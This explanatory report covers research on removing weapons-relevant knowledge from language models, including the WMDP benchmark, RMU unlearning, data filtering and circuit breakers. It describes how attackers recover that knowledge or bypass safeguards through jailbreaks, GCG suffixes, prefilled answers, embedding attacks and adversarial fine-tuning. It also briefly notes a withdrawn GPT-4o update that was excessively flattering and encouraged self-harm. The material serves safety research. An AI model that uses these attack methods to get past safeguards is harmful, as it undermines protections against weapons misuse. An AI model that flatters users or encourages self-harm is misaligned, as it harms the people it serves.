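# Removing Weapons-Relevant Knowledge from AI Models: Outside Research and What Frontier Developers Did with It

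## What does it mean to remove dangerous knowledge from a language model?

A large language model is a program that learns to write from an enormous collection of existing text. Some of the science it learns would help a person trying to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Removing dangerous knowledge means leaving a model unable to give that help. With the best-known safeguards, developers instead leave the knowledge in the model, train the model to decline certain requests, and screen its inputs and outputs.

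According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, several developers released models in 2025 with added safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Researchers outside those companies were meanwhile working on ways to remove dangerous knowledge from models. The two approaches are unlearning, which deletes the knowledge from a model that already has it, and pretraining data filtering, which keeps it out of the text the model learns from.

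### One article's path through a model

A published article on reverse genetics, a set of laboratory methods for reconstructing viruses, is dual-use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Vaccine researchers use these methods, and someone hoping to recreate a dangerous virus would want them too. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) place reverse genetics at the "build" stage of developing a biological weapon.

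The article starts out in the corpus, the text that developers collect from across the internet, clean, and strip of duplicates before training. Filtering happens at this stage, and software has to do it because a corpus can hold hundreds of millions of documents. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a word list to flag suspect documents and, in one version of its filter, a small classifier to judge the flagged ones. A document that fails never reaches the model, but the facts in it still might, through a textbook chapter or a thesis in another language. If the filter misses those copies, the model will still learn much of what the article would have taught it. A filter strict enough to catch them all would also remove a good deal of harmless biology.

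Next, in pretraining, the model goes through the corpus piece by piece, predicting what follows. The training procedure uses its errors to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units connect. This takes weeks or months. Whatever the model has kept of the article is then spread across those weights, mixed in with the rest of its biology knowledge, so no engineer can look up "reverse genetics" and delete the entry. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that knowledge a model has absorbed is hard to remove or even to change much.

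A freshly pretrained model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material. At this stage they also train the model to refuse harmful requests, but refusal training leaves hazardous knowledge in the weights. Unlearning also modifies an already trained model, but it aims to remove that knowledge. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced, scrambles the values a model computes internally when it processes hazardous text.

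A classifier safeguard acts at deployment, when the developer builds the model into a product and opens it to users. It is a separate model that screens what users type and what the main model answers, and blocks dangerous exchanges. It does not change the main model's weights.

Even a model that never met the article in training can fetch and use it if the model can search the web, as many deployed models can. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. They point out that a person with the same search tool could find the passage without any model, which would limit the harm the model adds. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model that knows virology may also search the field better than one that does not, just as human experts search their own field better than novices do. If so, removing that knowledge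 would still limit what a model with web access could do. To their knowledge, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

### Declining and not knowing

Neither a model trained to refuse nor a model that lacks the knowledge will give a useful answer about the article. They differ when someone gets past the refusal, most often with a jailbreak, a prompt that draws out behaviour the developer trained the model to avoid. The refusing model will then give the article's contents more or less whole, while the model that lacks the knowledge will cooperate but have nothing useful to give. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* post, a summary of the paper of the same name, gives the example of a model that does not know how to make a bomb, which is unlikely to be of help even if it never refuses a question on the subject. Li and colleagues had argued the same for unlearned models a year earlier.

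Jailbreaks and similar attacks succeed often enough for this to matter. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that skilled attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. That figure comes from a discussion of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, so it is only a rough guide to how often a weapons question would get past safeguards.

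The two kinds of model can look the same from outside, so researchers need tests that go beyond the model's answers. Li and colleagues asked four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%, but they knew that a score near 25% could mean either that the model lacked the knowledge or that its answers failed to show it. They therefore trained a probe, a simple classifier that looks for the right answer in the model's internal activations. A harsher test is to fine-tune the model briefly and see how fast the ability returns. A rapid return suggests that the knowledge was there all along. If the model learns the subject about as slowly as one that was never trained on it, the knowledge was probably missing. To explain rapid returns, O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues' 2023 explanation that ordinary fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and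 typically adds a thin "wrapper" that more fine-tuning can remove.

Removal is therefore a matter of degree. Casper and colleagues argue that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that the practical goal is to make this burdensome. Tamper resistance is how much of this fine-tuning a safeguard can withstand. Researchers disagree about how tamper-resistant unlearning is. Li and colleagues acknowledged that their method, RMU, which changes only three of a model's layers, might obscure knowledge more than it erases it.

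### Who holds the weights

How much this matters depends on who has the model. A closed model stays on its developer's computers (or a partner's), and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", but the term is loose because the release seldom includes the training data.

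The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, shut accounts, quickly add a classifier, or withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that outside testers had found excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. Casper and colleagues compare that episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than 3 million downloads a month. If OpenAI stopped distributing it, existing copies would still work. A developer can publish a classifier alongside open weights, as Casper and colleagues recommend, but anyone running the model can leave the classifier out.

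Refusal training remains in a model when its weights are copied, but it is easy to remove. Adversarial fine-tuning (further training meant to restore or add a harmful ability) can remove it, and fine-tuning with no ill intent sometimes removes it too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, describes how a capable team can strip a model's safeguards and post the result, after which ordinary users need only download it. It adds that the largest models take serious computing power to run and fine-tune, so for now the danger comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

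For open-weight models, what the model knows is most of what the developer can still control. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers have to intervene earlier, in the training data, because a user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned. That is true, but a user with suitable data can still teach the model the capability from scratch. Li and colleagues raised this objection to filtering in 2024. It was one reason they favoured unlearning, at least for closed models, where a company can apply it after any fine-tuning by customers, as the last step before serving the model. They did not claim that unlearning would stop someone with the weights from teaching the knowledge back. EleutherAI started from that gap and criticised researchers for continuing to adapt safeguards built for company-run services to models that anyone can alter.

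Removal is useful for closed models too. O'Brien and colleagues argue that classifiers will reduce successful attacks without ending them, so removing dangerous knowledge from the model provides a second line of defence. But removal also deprives legitimate virologists and security engineers of a useful tool. Li and colleagues proposed giving the public a model with the knowledge removed and vetted users the full version, which only a closed developer can enforce.

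### The outside groups and their stand-in for danger

To check that a model lacks a piece of dangerous knowledge, researchers have to write that knowledge down as a test, and a public test of weapon-making would itself be a hazard. They can instead test proxy knowledge, which is close to what a weapon-maker would need but safe to publish. Li and colleagues chose questions whose subject is a precursor to, a component of or closely related to something dangerous. For example, published research on making existing pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to designing new ones. Their Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Low scores are more informative than high ones, because a model that scores low probably lacks knowledge a weapon-maker would want, while a model that scores high may still be unable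 to put the steps together.

Five organisations did most of the outside work. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, led the project that produced WMDP and RMU. Several people from SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, were co-authors, and Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers, also took part. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains and publishes open models, did the pretraining and filtering for *Deep Ignorance*. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, led the attacks on EleutherAI's models.

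O'Brien and Casper led *Deep Ignorance* and are listed first on the later *Open Technical Problems*, whose other authors include staff of the Center for AI Safety and the UK institute. When *Open Technical Problems* describes data curation as effective, it is partly evaluating its own authors' experiments.

### Five levels of uptake

Uptake means what a developer did with outside work of this kind. In the examples below, a fictional company called Larkfield is about to release a new model.

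| Level | What Larkfield's public record would show |
|---|---|
| Used the method itself | Larkfield runs RMU on the model before release and publishes the scores. |
| Built its own version | Larkfield writes its own classifier for weapons-related chemistry, removes what it flags from the corpus, and trains the model on the rest. |
| Used only the benchmark or evidence | Larkfield reports the model's WMDP score as a measure of what it knows, then relies on refusals and classifiers. |
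| Tested the idea and set it aside | Larkfield's researchers publish a trial in which unlearning spoiled the model's answers to medical students, and the company releases the model without it. |
| Left no public record | Nothing that Larkfield or its staff have published mentions removal. |

A company can be at different levels for unlearning and filtering, since it may try one and not the other. Reaching the second level also doesn't establish whether outside research influenced the company. The idea of filtering is older than *Deep Ignorance*. Li and colleagues cited a 2021 proposal in their 2024 paper. A developer that built its own filter may have followed the outside researchers, acted before them, or never read their work. Determining which requires further evidence, such as a citation or a date.

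### What the public record can and cannot show

Developers share some information about these decisions in system cards, research papers, and occasional posts or interviews by employees. A system card, which some developers call a model card, usually accompanies a major model and describes the tests they ran and the safeguards they applied. Research papers cover fewer things in more detail. Employees' remarks are the weakest evidence, since they may describe only one team or a plan that later changed.

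An outsider can learn from such material that a company says it filtered its data, roughly when, and how the model scored afterwards, but checking the claim is harder. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what frontier developers had disclosed by August 2025 and found several that mentioned filtering. None gave precise details of what they had removed, how, how much, or how they had judged the result. Casper and colleagues faced the same lack of detail when they tried to work out why filtering had succeeded in some projects and failed in others.

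If a model trained on filtered data scores low on a test of dangerous knowledge, the filtering did not necessarily cause the low score. EleutherAI could make a causal claim because it trained matched models that differed only in their data. To make the same comparison for a frontier model, a company would have to pay for a second training run on unfiltered data. Developers have also rarely published results from the fine-tuning test that shows whether a model lacks the knowledge or only refuses to share it. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release.

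A company's silence is weak evidence of what it does, because it may have other reasons to keep quiet. EleutherAI names competition and the risk of copyright suits over training data, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that some secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets. The fifth level therefore describes only the public record, and a company on it may still filter heavily. The fourth level probably has too few entries, because a company that tries unlearning, dislikes the result and moves on has little reason to publish the experiment.

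## How does representation misdirection work, and what did it achieve?

Li and colleagues built the WMDP benchmark and the RMU method together. They thought research on unlearning hazardous knowledge had stalled for lack of a public test. Without one, outside researchers had no common way to show what a model knew before and after unlearning.

### Writing a test that is safe to publish

In early 2024, governments and the large AI companies were already testing models for dangerous abilities, but they kept the tests private. Li and colleagues also thought the tests were too narrow. A company might check whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon by one particular route, but a model that couldn't help with that route might still help with another. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told TIME that several labs had shown models could do harm, but that no benchmark let people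 compare how dangerous different models were.

The question-writers started from threat models, which are accounts of how an attacker would proceed and where a language model could help. For biology, they used a standard chain that runs from an idea, through repeated rounds of designing, building, testing and learning, to release. They concentrated on agents that spread from person to person and gave less space to lethal agents that don't, such as anthrax. For cybersecurity, they followed an attack from scouting a target, through finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, to breaking in and keeping control. They put most weight on finding and exploiting weaknesses, because that takes the most skill and because much less skilled people can use the packaged result. By subtraction from their published counts, 1,242 of the 1,987 cyber questions cover these steps, and only 20 cover scouting.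 There are 408 chemistry questions, compared with 1,273 on biology, and they run from buying materials to deploying a weapon.

The WMDP paper sorts knowledge into three levels of hazard. The bottom level is general biology, which a model should keep, and the top level includes things like a recipe for smallpox. WMDP's questions cover the level between, which includes expert virology and reverse genetics. One sample question that TIME printed asks which feature of the Epstein-Barr virus scientists often exploit when they study herpesviruses. Where a topic in chemistry ranges from harmless to very dangerous, the questions fall near the boundary. The cyberweapons questions cover individual components that are useful mainly to attackers. The researchers were betting that a model stripped of the middle level would also lose most of the top level.

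At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team dropped any that specialists flagged as sensitive. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts reviewed each question in those fields. Outside lawyers helped the team check the questions against US export rules for arms and sensitive technology. The work cost more than $200,000. According to TIME, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI paid the experts $200,000 for their time, and Anjali Gopal of SecureBio said that much of the labour went into finding questions that tested dangerous knowledge but could still be published. The first release had 4,157 questions, and the version that Li and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning that summer had 3,668.

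During the checks, the team removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive and kept them as a private set. Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before unlearning and after it. This is good evidence that the public questions can stand in for the more sensitive ones, though it comes from one model and one field, and the same project produced both sets.

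A high WMDP score is less informative than a low one, as GPT-4 shows. It answered 82.2% of the biology questions correctly, yet TIME cited research suggesting that it helped would-be bioterrorists no more than internet access did. Li and colleagues themselves warned that relying on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety, and multiple-choice questions also have weaknesses.

The team wrote chemistry questions but did not try to unlearn chemistry. In the paper, they say only that they were less certain the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities. TIME reported that the researchers also judged dangerous chemistry to be much harder to separate from ordinary chemistry, and thought it could do less damage. Li and colleagues accepted that the difficulty of separation also counts to some extent against unlearning cybersecurity, where most knowledge serves defenders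 as well as attackers. They thought the biology questions were probably the best guide to removal, because some biological knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, is of little use to people developing countermeasures.

### The algorithm

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called its activation, and passes that list to the next layer. RMU changes the model so that hazardous text produces badly distorted activations at one fairly early layer, leaving the later layers with input they can't process. Activations on other text should stay the same.

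The procedure needs two collections of text, one of which, the forget set, represents the knowledge the model should lose. For biology, the forget set consisted of the scientific papers from which the experts had written the WMDP questions. For cybersecurity, the team searched the code-sharing site GitHub, had another language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for how much technical detail on attacking systems it contained, and kept those that scored 9 or 10. The procedure doesn't use the WMDP questions themselves, so a falling score can't come from the model learning to fail those particular items. It also doesn't need truly hazardous text. The Center for AI Safety's *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs*, a newsletter issue on the project, explains that gathering such text would be a risk because someone could leak or steal it, so the method removes whole topics instead.

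The retain set represents what the model should keep. The researchers first built it from general biology papers and ordinary programming material. However, RMU worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set, because closely related text retaught the model some of what RMU was removing. They used Wikipedia articles instead.

Training starts with two copies of the model. One copy is frozen and serves as a reference, while the other changes. The researchers choose a layer, numbered $\ell$, and draw a random direction $u$: a list as long as an activation, with every entry drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the whole scaled to length 1. They draw it once and keep it for the entire run. The forget loss measures how far the changing model's activations on hazardous text are from a point a long way out in that direction:

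$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,u\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $D_{\text{forget}}$ is the forget set, $x_f$ a passage from it, $N_f$ the number of tokens in the passage, and $t$ one of those tokens. $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the changing model's activation for that token at layer $\ell$. The number $c$ sets how far the target lies from zero. The double bars with the small 2 mean squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries in the two lists. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over passages.

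The retain loss measures how far the changing model has drifted from the frozen one on ordinary text:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{N_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert^2\right]$$

The symbols match those above, with $r$ for retain, and $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ is the frozen copy's activation at the same layer. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two:

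$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

A large $\alpha$ heavily penalizes damage to the model's handling of ordinary text. At each step the procedure takes a batch of forget text and a batch of retain text, computes $L$, and slightly adjusts the weights to lower it. To remove both subjects, the researchers alternated between biology and cybersecurity. The procedure changes only the weights in the parts of layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$ called MLPs, which the researchers regarded as where a model stores knowledge. Since nothing after layer $\ell$ enters the calculation, the method needs little memory and can handle large models.

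A toy case with two-number activations shows how the forget and retain losses trade off. Let $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1, and let $c = 10$, so the target is $(6, 8)$. Suppose the original model gives a hazardous token the activation $(2, -1)$ and a harmless token $(3, 1)$. At the start the forget loss is $(2-6)^2 + (-1-8)^2 = 16 + 81 = 97$, and the retain loss is 0 because the two copies of the model are identical. After some training, the hazardous token might give $(5, 7)$ and the harmless one $(3.1, 0.9)$. The forget loss is then $1 + 1 = 2$ and the retain loss is $0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02$. With $\alpha = 100$, the total is $2 + 2 = 4$. If the same updates had moved the harmless activation to $(4, 1)$, the retain loss would be 1 and the total 102, which is higher than the starting total of 97.

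In this example the hazardous activation also grew from a length of about 2.2 to about 8.6, and in real models this growth seems to be what makes the method effective. Li and colleagues learned this from an earlier version, CUT, which they released on 5 March 2024. The name stands for Contrastive Unlearn Tuning, according to DailyAI's *WMDP measures and reduces LLM malicious use with unlearning* (2024). CUT pushed activations in a direction meant to make the model behave like a novice in the subject. When the team analyzed the method, they found that its effect came from making the activations longer and that the direction hardly mattered. A random vector of the same length worked as well, so they dropped the novice direction and renamed the method. A copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms dates the change to 23 April 2024.

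The settings differ widely between models. The team used layer 7, $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$ for Zephyr-7B, and layer 15, $c = 300$ and $\alpha = 350$ for Yi-34B, having found such values by trial and error. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, by Dang, Pham and colleagues, explains part of the pattern. Activations tend to be longer in later layers. With $c$ kept at 6.5 on Zephyr-7B, RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 but failed from layer 11 onwards, where the activations on hazardous text were already longer than the target and training left them unchanged. The paper's variant, Adaptive RMU, sets the target length for each passage as a multiple of the activation's original length. At layer 7 it lowered Zephyr's biology score to 23.7%, against 28.8% for their own run of ordinary RMU, but reduced general knowledge by about two points more.

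They also worked out that, if unlearning goes well, every token of a hazardous passage reaches the later layers as almost the same list of numbers, $c\,u$. This leaves the model with almost no information for choosing its next word. Consistent with this, on 3,260 WMDP questions the treated Zephyr gave lower scores than the original to the words it chose, and its answers to such questions tend to be wrong or nonsensical.

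### What RMU removed and what it damaged

Li and colleagues tested RMU on the open-weight chat models Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B. They measured the damage to the models' general abilities with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects, and MT-Bench, which has GPT-4 grade a model's replies in short conversations. The table gives scores before and after unlearning. Scores are percentages, with 25% expected from guessing, except in the MT-Bench row.

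| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| WMDP chemistry (not targeted) | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
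| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 → 7.10 | 7.65 → 7.59 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

The right baseline for the WMDP scores is chance. Zephyr's biology score was 38.7 points above chance before RMU and fell by 32.5 points, or 84% of that gap. Across all three models and both subjects, the drop was between 79% and 89% of the gap. RMU therefore removed most of what the questions could detect, but some remained in every case.

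Three older methods that the team applied to Zephyr-7B did much worse. SCRUB, which damaged general knowledge the least, lowered the biology score to 43.8%, but it also lowered the MMLU score by seven points and the MT-Bench score from 7.33 to 1.43, which means the model could barely hold a conversation. The comparison is a little unfair to SCRUB, as the team acknowledged, because it works poorly without most of the relevant training data.

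RMU lowered overall MMLU scores by only one or two points, but MMLU covers so many subjects that large losses in two of them hardly change the average. Zephyr and Yi dropped to about chance on the virology questions, which are introductory and which the researchers had wanted the models to still be able to answer. Computer security scores fell by 20 points or more in every model. Scores in college biology and college computer science mostly held up, so the damage was concentrated in the subjects closest to the target, where students, nurses and network administrators would also have questions. The researchers pointed to the Wikipedia retain set as a likely cause, because it gives the method little indication of where ordinary virology stops and hazardous virology begins.

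The researchers also tried removing three harmless subjects, and the damage to related knowledge varied widely by subject. Removing economics from Zephyr-7B lowered its score on econometrics, a neighbouring subject, from 45.6% to 41.2%. Removing law lowered the law score from 56.7% to 27.8%, but it also lowered the score on jurisprudence, which the model was supposed to keep, from 71.3% to 37.0%.

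### Was the knowledge gone?

Besides reporting low scores, Li and colleagues argued that an attacker could not recover the knowledge, and supported this with two tests. In one, they trained linear probes to read the answers to half of the biology and cyber questions from the treated model's activations at every layer, then tested the probes on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than guessing. However, linear probes can only add up activations with fixed weights, so they would miss knowledge that the model stored in a more complex form.

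The other test used GCG, an automated jailbreak that searches for a string of characters that makes a model answer when added to a prompt. It chooses which characters to try next using the model's gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output. The researchers took one biology question and one cyber question, each worded so that the original Yi-34B refused to answer. GCG broke through the original model's refusals in fewer than 50 steps. After 2,500 steps against the treated model, which took more than seven hours on a powerful chip, the model still produced only gibberish.

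The experiment used only two prompts on one model and was described as qualitative, so it is only a demonstration. The analysis by Dang and colleagues also offers a less reassuring explanation for the result. When every hazardous token produces nearly the same activation, changing the prompt hardly affects later layers, so the gradients that GCG relies on shrink towards zero. Dang and colleagues counted this as a strength of RMU, and against GCG it is one. But the gradients would shrink whether the knowledge had been removed from the weights or the scrambled layers were only blocking access to it, and an attacker who doesn't depend on those gradients may do better. Researchers did later recover much of the knowledge by other means.

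Li and colleagues had already found one such means. After applying RMU to Mistral-7B, they fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget set until the training loss levelled off, and its WMDP cyber score recovered. Because they retrained it on the text that defined what it should forget, the result doesn't show how much of the knowledge had survived and how much the model learned again. It does show that RMU gives little protection once someone has the weights and suitable text. The Center for AI Safety acknowledged in its newsletter that the method did not reduce the risk from open models, and recommended it for closed ones.

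Outside observers also had doubts about the method for closed models. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told TIME that it is easy to test whether a model answers questions, but that such a test may not show whether the information has been removed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied that his team had tried several ways to recover the knowledge. He agreed with Bogen that developers should never rely on a single safeguard.

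### Circuit breaking

Three months after WMDP, some of the same researchers used the idea to try to interrupt a model as it starts to produce something harmful (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*). RMU targets a subject, so a treated model does badly on virology questions regardless of who asks or why. Circuit breaking instead targets the internal state a model enters when complying with a harmful request. The harms covered range from cybercrime to harassment, and a model may keep its textbook knowledge of all of them.

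Instead of scientific papers, the researchers trained on short harmful requests and answers written by a language model without safeguards. For models that already refuse such requests, they removed the request and kept the harmful answer, so that training would reach the internal states that follow a failed refusal. The retain set held ordinary conversations, harmless questions that sound alarming, and, for one of the models, examples of proper refusals.

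The loss is different as well. RMU drives activations towards a fixed, distant point, and the researcher has to find a suitable distance $c$ by trial and error. Zou and colleagues asked only that an activation stop pointing where it used to point:

$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\left(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{original}}, h_{\text{new}})\right)$$

Here $h_{\text{original}}$ is the untouched model's activation on a harmful passage and $h_{\text{new}}$ is the changed model's. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The rerouting loss is the larger of the cosine and zero, so moving past a right angle doesn't lower it further. In the toy example the hazardous activation was $(2, -1)$, and RMU pushed it towards $(6, 8)$. The rerouting loss would be zero at $(1, 2)$, because $2 \times 1 + (-1) \times 2 = 0$. It uses no random target or length. A second term, much like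 RMU's retain loss, keeps activations on ordinary text in place. When Zou and colleagues used RMU's own loss in their set-up, training failed to converge.

They then attacked the treated models in ten ways, using both prompts and white-box attacks (which use access to the model's internals), and counted how often each model complied with harmful requests. The average compliance rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B, a Meta model, and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B. One of the attacks writes the opening words of a compliant answer for the model, which usually defeats refusal training because the model tends to continue as it began. Its success rate against Llama-3-8B dropped from 84.9% to 3.3%. The score on MT-Bench, a test of general ability, barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00. The treated Llama refused 6.2% of harmless requests, up from 2.2%, although Claude 3 Opus, a commercial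 model, refused 20.6% of the same set.

The researchers also tried leaving the activations unchanged and training a small classifier to monitor them and stop the answer when it detected harm. On five of the tests, this cut Llama's average from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for rerouting. The attackers in these tests did not know about the classifier and did not try to fool it, so the result probably overstates how well the classifier works.

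Later work soon challenged the rerouting results too. Zou and colleagues had tested an attack that bypasses words and adjusts the numbers a model receives as input, and it succeeded against the treated Llama 9.6% of the time. A month later, in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) made a few simple changes to that kind of attack and succeeded every time. Zou and colleagues had called this kind of attack unrealistically strong. Someone typing into a company's chatbot can't use it, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can.

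## Does unlearning remove knowledge or hide it?

If unlearning has removed a piece of knowledge from a model, recovering it should take about as much effort as teaching it from scratch. Since 2024, several groups have tested this on RMU and competing methods. In most tests the knowledge came back quickly, and the one method that resisted recovery for longer had serious drawbacks.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave the idea an exact form. Take a question that nobody could answer by general reasoning, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\theta$ the model's weights after training, and $U(\theta)$ its weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the fact if and only if

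$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Had the true answer been 1949, the model would have read different text in training, but after successful unlearning its weights would show no trace of the difference. Nobody can compute this for a real language model. Researchers instead attack the model and count what they recover, which can prove that knowledge survived but can't quite prove that it is gone.

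### Why a score at chance is not enough

A model can score at chance on WMDP and still have the knowledge being tested. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a model that had undergone TAR, a kind of unlearning designed to survive fine-tuning. The model scored at chance in WMDP's standard question format. It scored above 45% when the researchers asked the same questions in the chat format it normally uses and had GPT-4o or a person identify the chosen answer in its reply.

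TAR's developers had meanwhile found that biology text had slipped into the material the model was supposed to keep, and they released a corrected version. Changing the format no longer helped the corrected model, but the model now often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

Probing a model's activations can't establish whether unlearning removed the knowledge, because a model can hold information in its weights that it doesn't bring into its activations. Li and colleagues' probes found almost none of the targeted knowledge in the activations of RMU models, but Deeb and Roger note that people can still jailbreak RMU models on which probes fail.

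Two years later, this kind of testing was still common. According to *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that evaluates thirteen unlearning methods in AI agents, methods that alter a model's weights rely on the assumption that its answers to held-out questions are enough to show what it still knows. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene on the input, activations or output while the model runs. These do less damage to general ability, but they may suppress the answer without removing the knowledge.

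### Unlearning against ordinary safety training

Unlearning was meant to remove knowledge, which refusal training could not do. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested this by attacking models trained each way. They took the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that the WMDP team had published and made two more versions of the same model. They trained one with negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that makes chosen answers less likely, and the other with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard form of safety training. For DPO, they had GPT-4 write questions from the WMDP papers, then trained the model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer. The training therefore targeted the same subject in all three versions, and their scores on WMDP biology fell from 64.4% to between 28% and 30%.

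The team then tried to get the knowledge back. Apart from fine-tuning, their methods taught the models nothing new, so any answers those methods recovered must have come from what was already in the weights. The table shows the resulting percentage scores on the biology questions.

| How Łucki and colleagues looked for the knowledge | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the question normally | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
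| Reading an answer from the model's intermediate layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Fine-tuning on five examples from the forget set | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Removing particular directions from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Placing adversarial text before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting a small set of weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |

RMU resisted attack better than refusal training only when the researchers tried to read answers from intermediate layers. Every other attack recovered more knowledge from the RMU model than from the model trained to refuse. Deleting the 0.9% of the RMU model's weights that mattered for hazardous questions but not for general ones raised its score by 24 points.

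Five examples from the forget set might conceivably teach a model something, so the researchers also fine-tuned on material unrelated to the questions. Ten examples from the retain set, which by construction doesn't overlap with the hazardous material, raised RMU to 61.6%, DPO to 57.0% and NPO to 52.7%. A thousand restored all three models completely. Text unrelated to the questions is unlikely to have taught the models the answers.

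GCG, the automated jailbreak search, had failed against RMU in Li and colleagues' test. Łucki and colleagues changed the search's objective so that it looked for text that would keep the model from recognising a hazardous subject. They tuned it on six questions, and one piece of adversarial text then worked across the whole benchmark. The earlier failure was therefore due more to how the search was set up than to a lack of knowledge in the model.

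NPO held up better than the others in most of the tests, and Łucki and colleagues thought it showed signs of deeper unlearning. But it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, more than RMU did. The NPO model scored 52.1%, compared with 58.1% for the original and 57.1% for RMU, so some of its resistance may simply reflect a weaker model. The refusal-trained model scored lower still, at 49.7%.

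The recovered multiple-choice scores also overstate how much these attacks would have helped someone who wanted instructions. Some of the adversarial texts got the RMU model to converse about the hazardous subjects again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The texts that recovered the highest scores did not always restore its ability to converse.

### Noise over surviving knowledge

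RMU is so easy to reverse because of how it scrambles activations. The treated Zephyr-7B has learned to detect hazardous subjects and add nearly the same large vector to its activations, whatever the question.

The noise does not account for all of the loss, because removing it restores only part of the score. Blocking the single direction in which the model adds the noise restores fluent text and raises the biology score to 54.2%, a figure that Łucki and colleagues cite for comparison with their own method. This recovers 24.3 of the 34.5 points that RMU had removed, or about 70%. On cybersecurity, it recovers about 45%.

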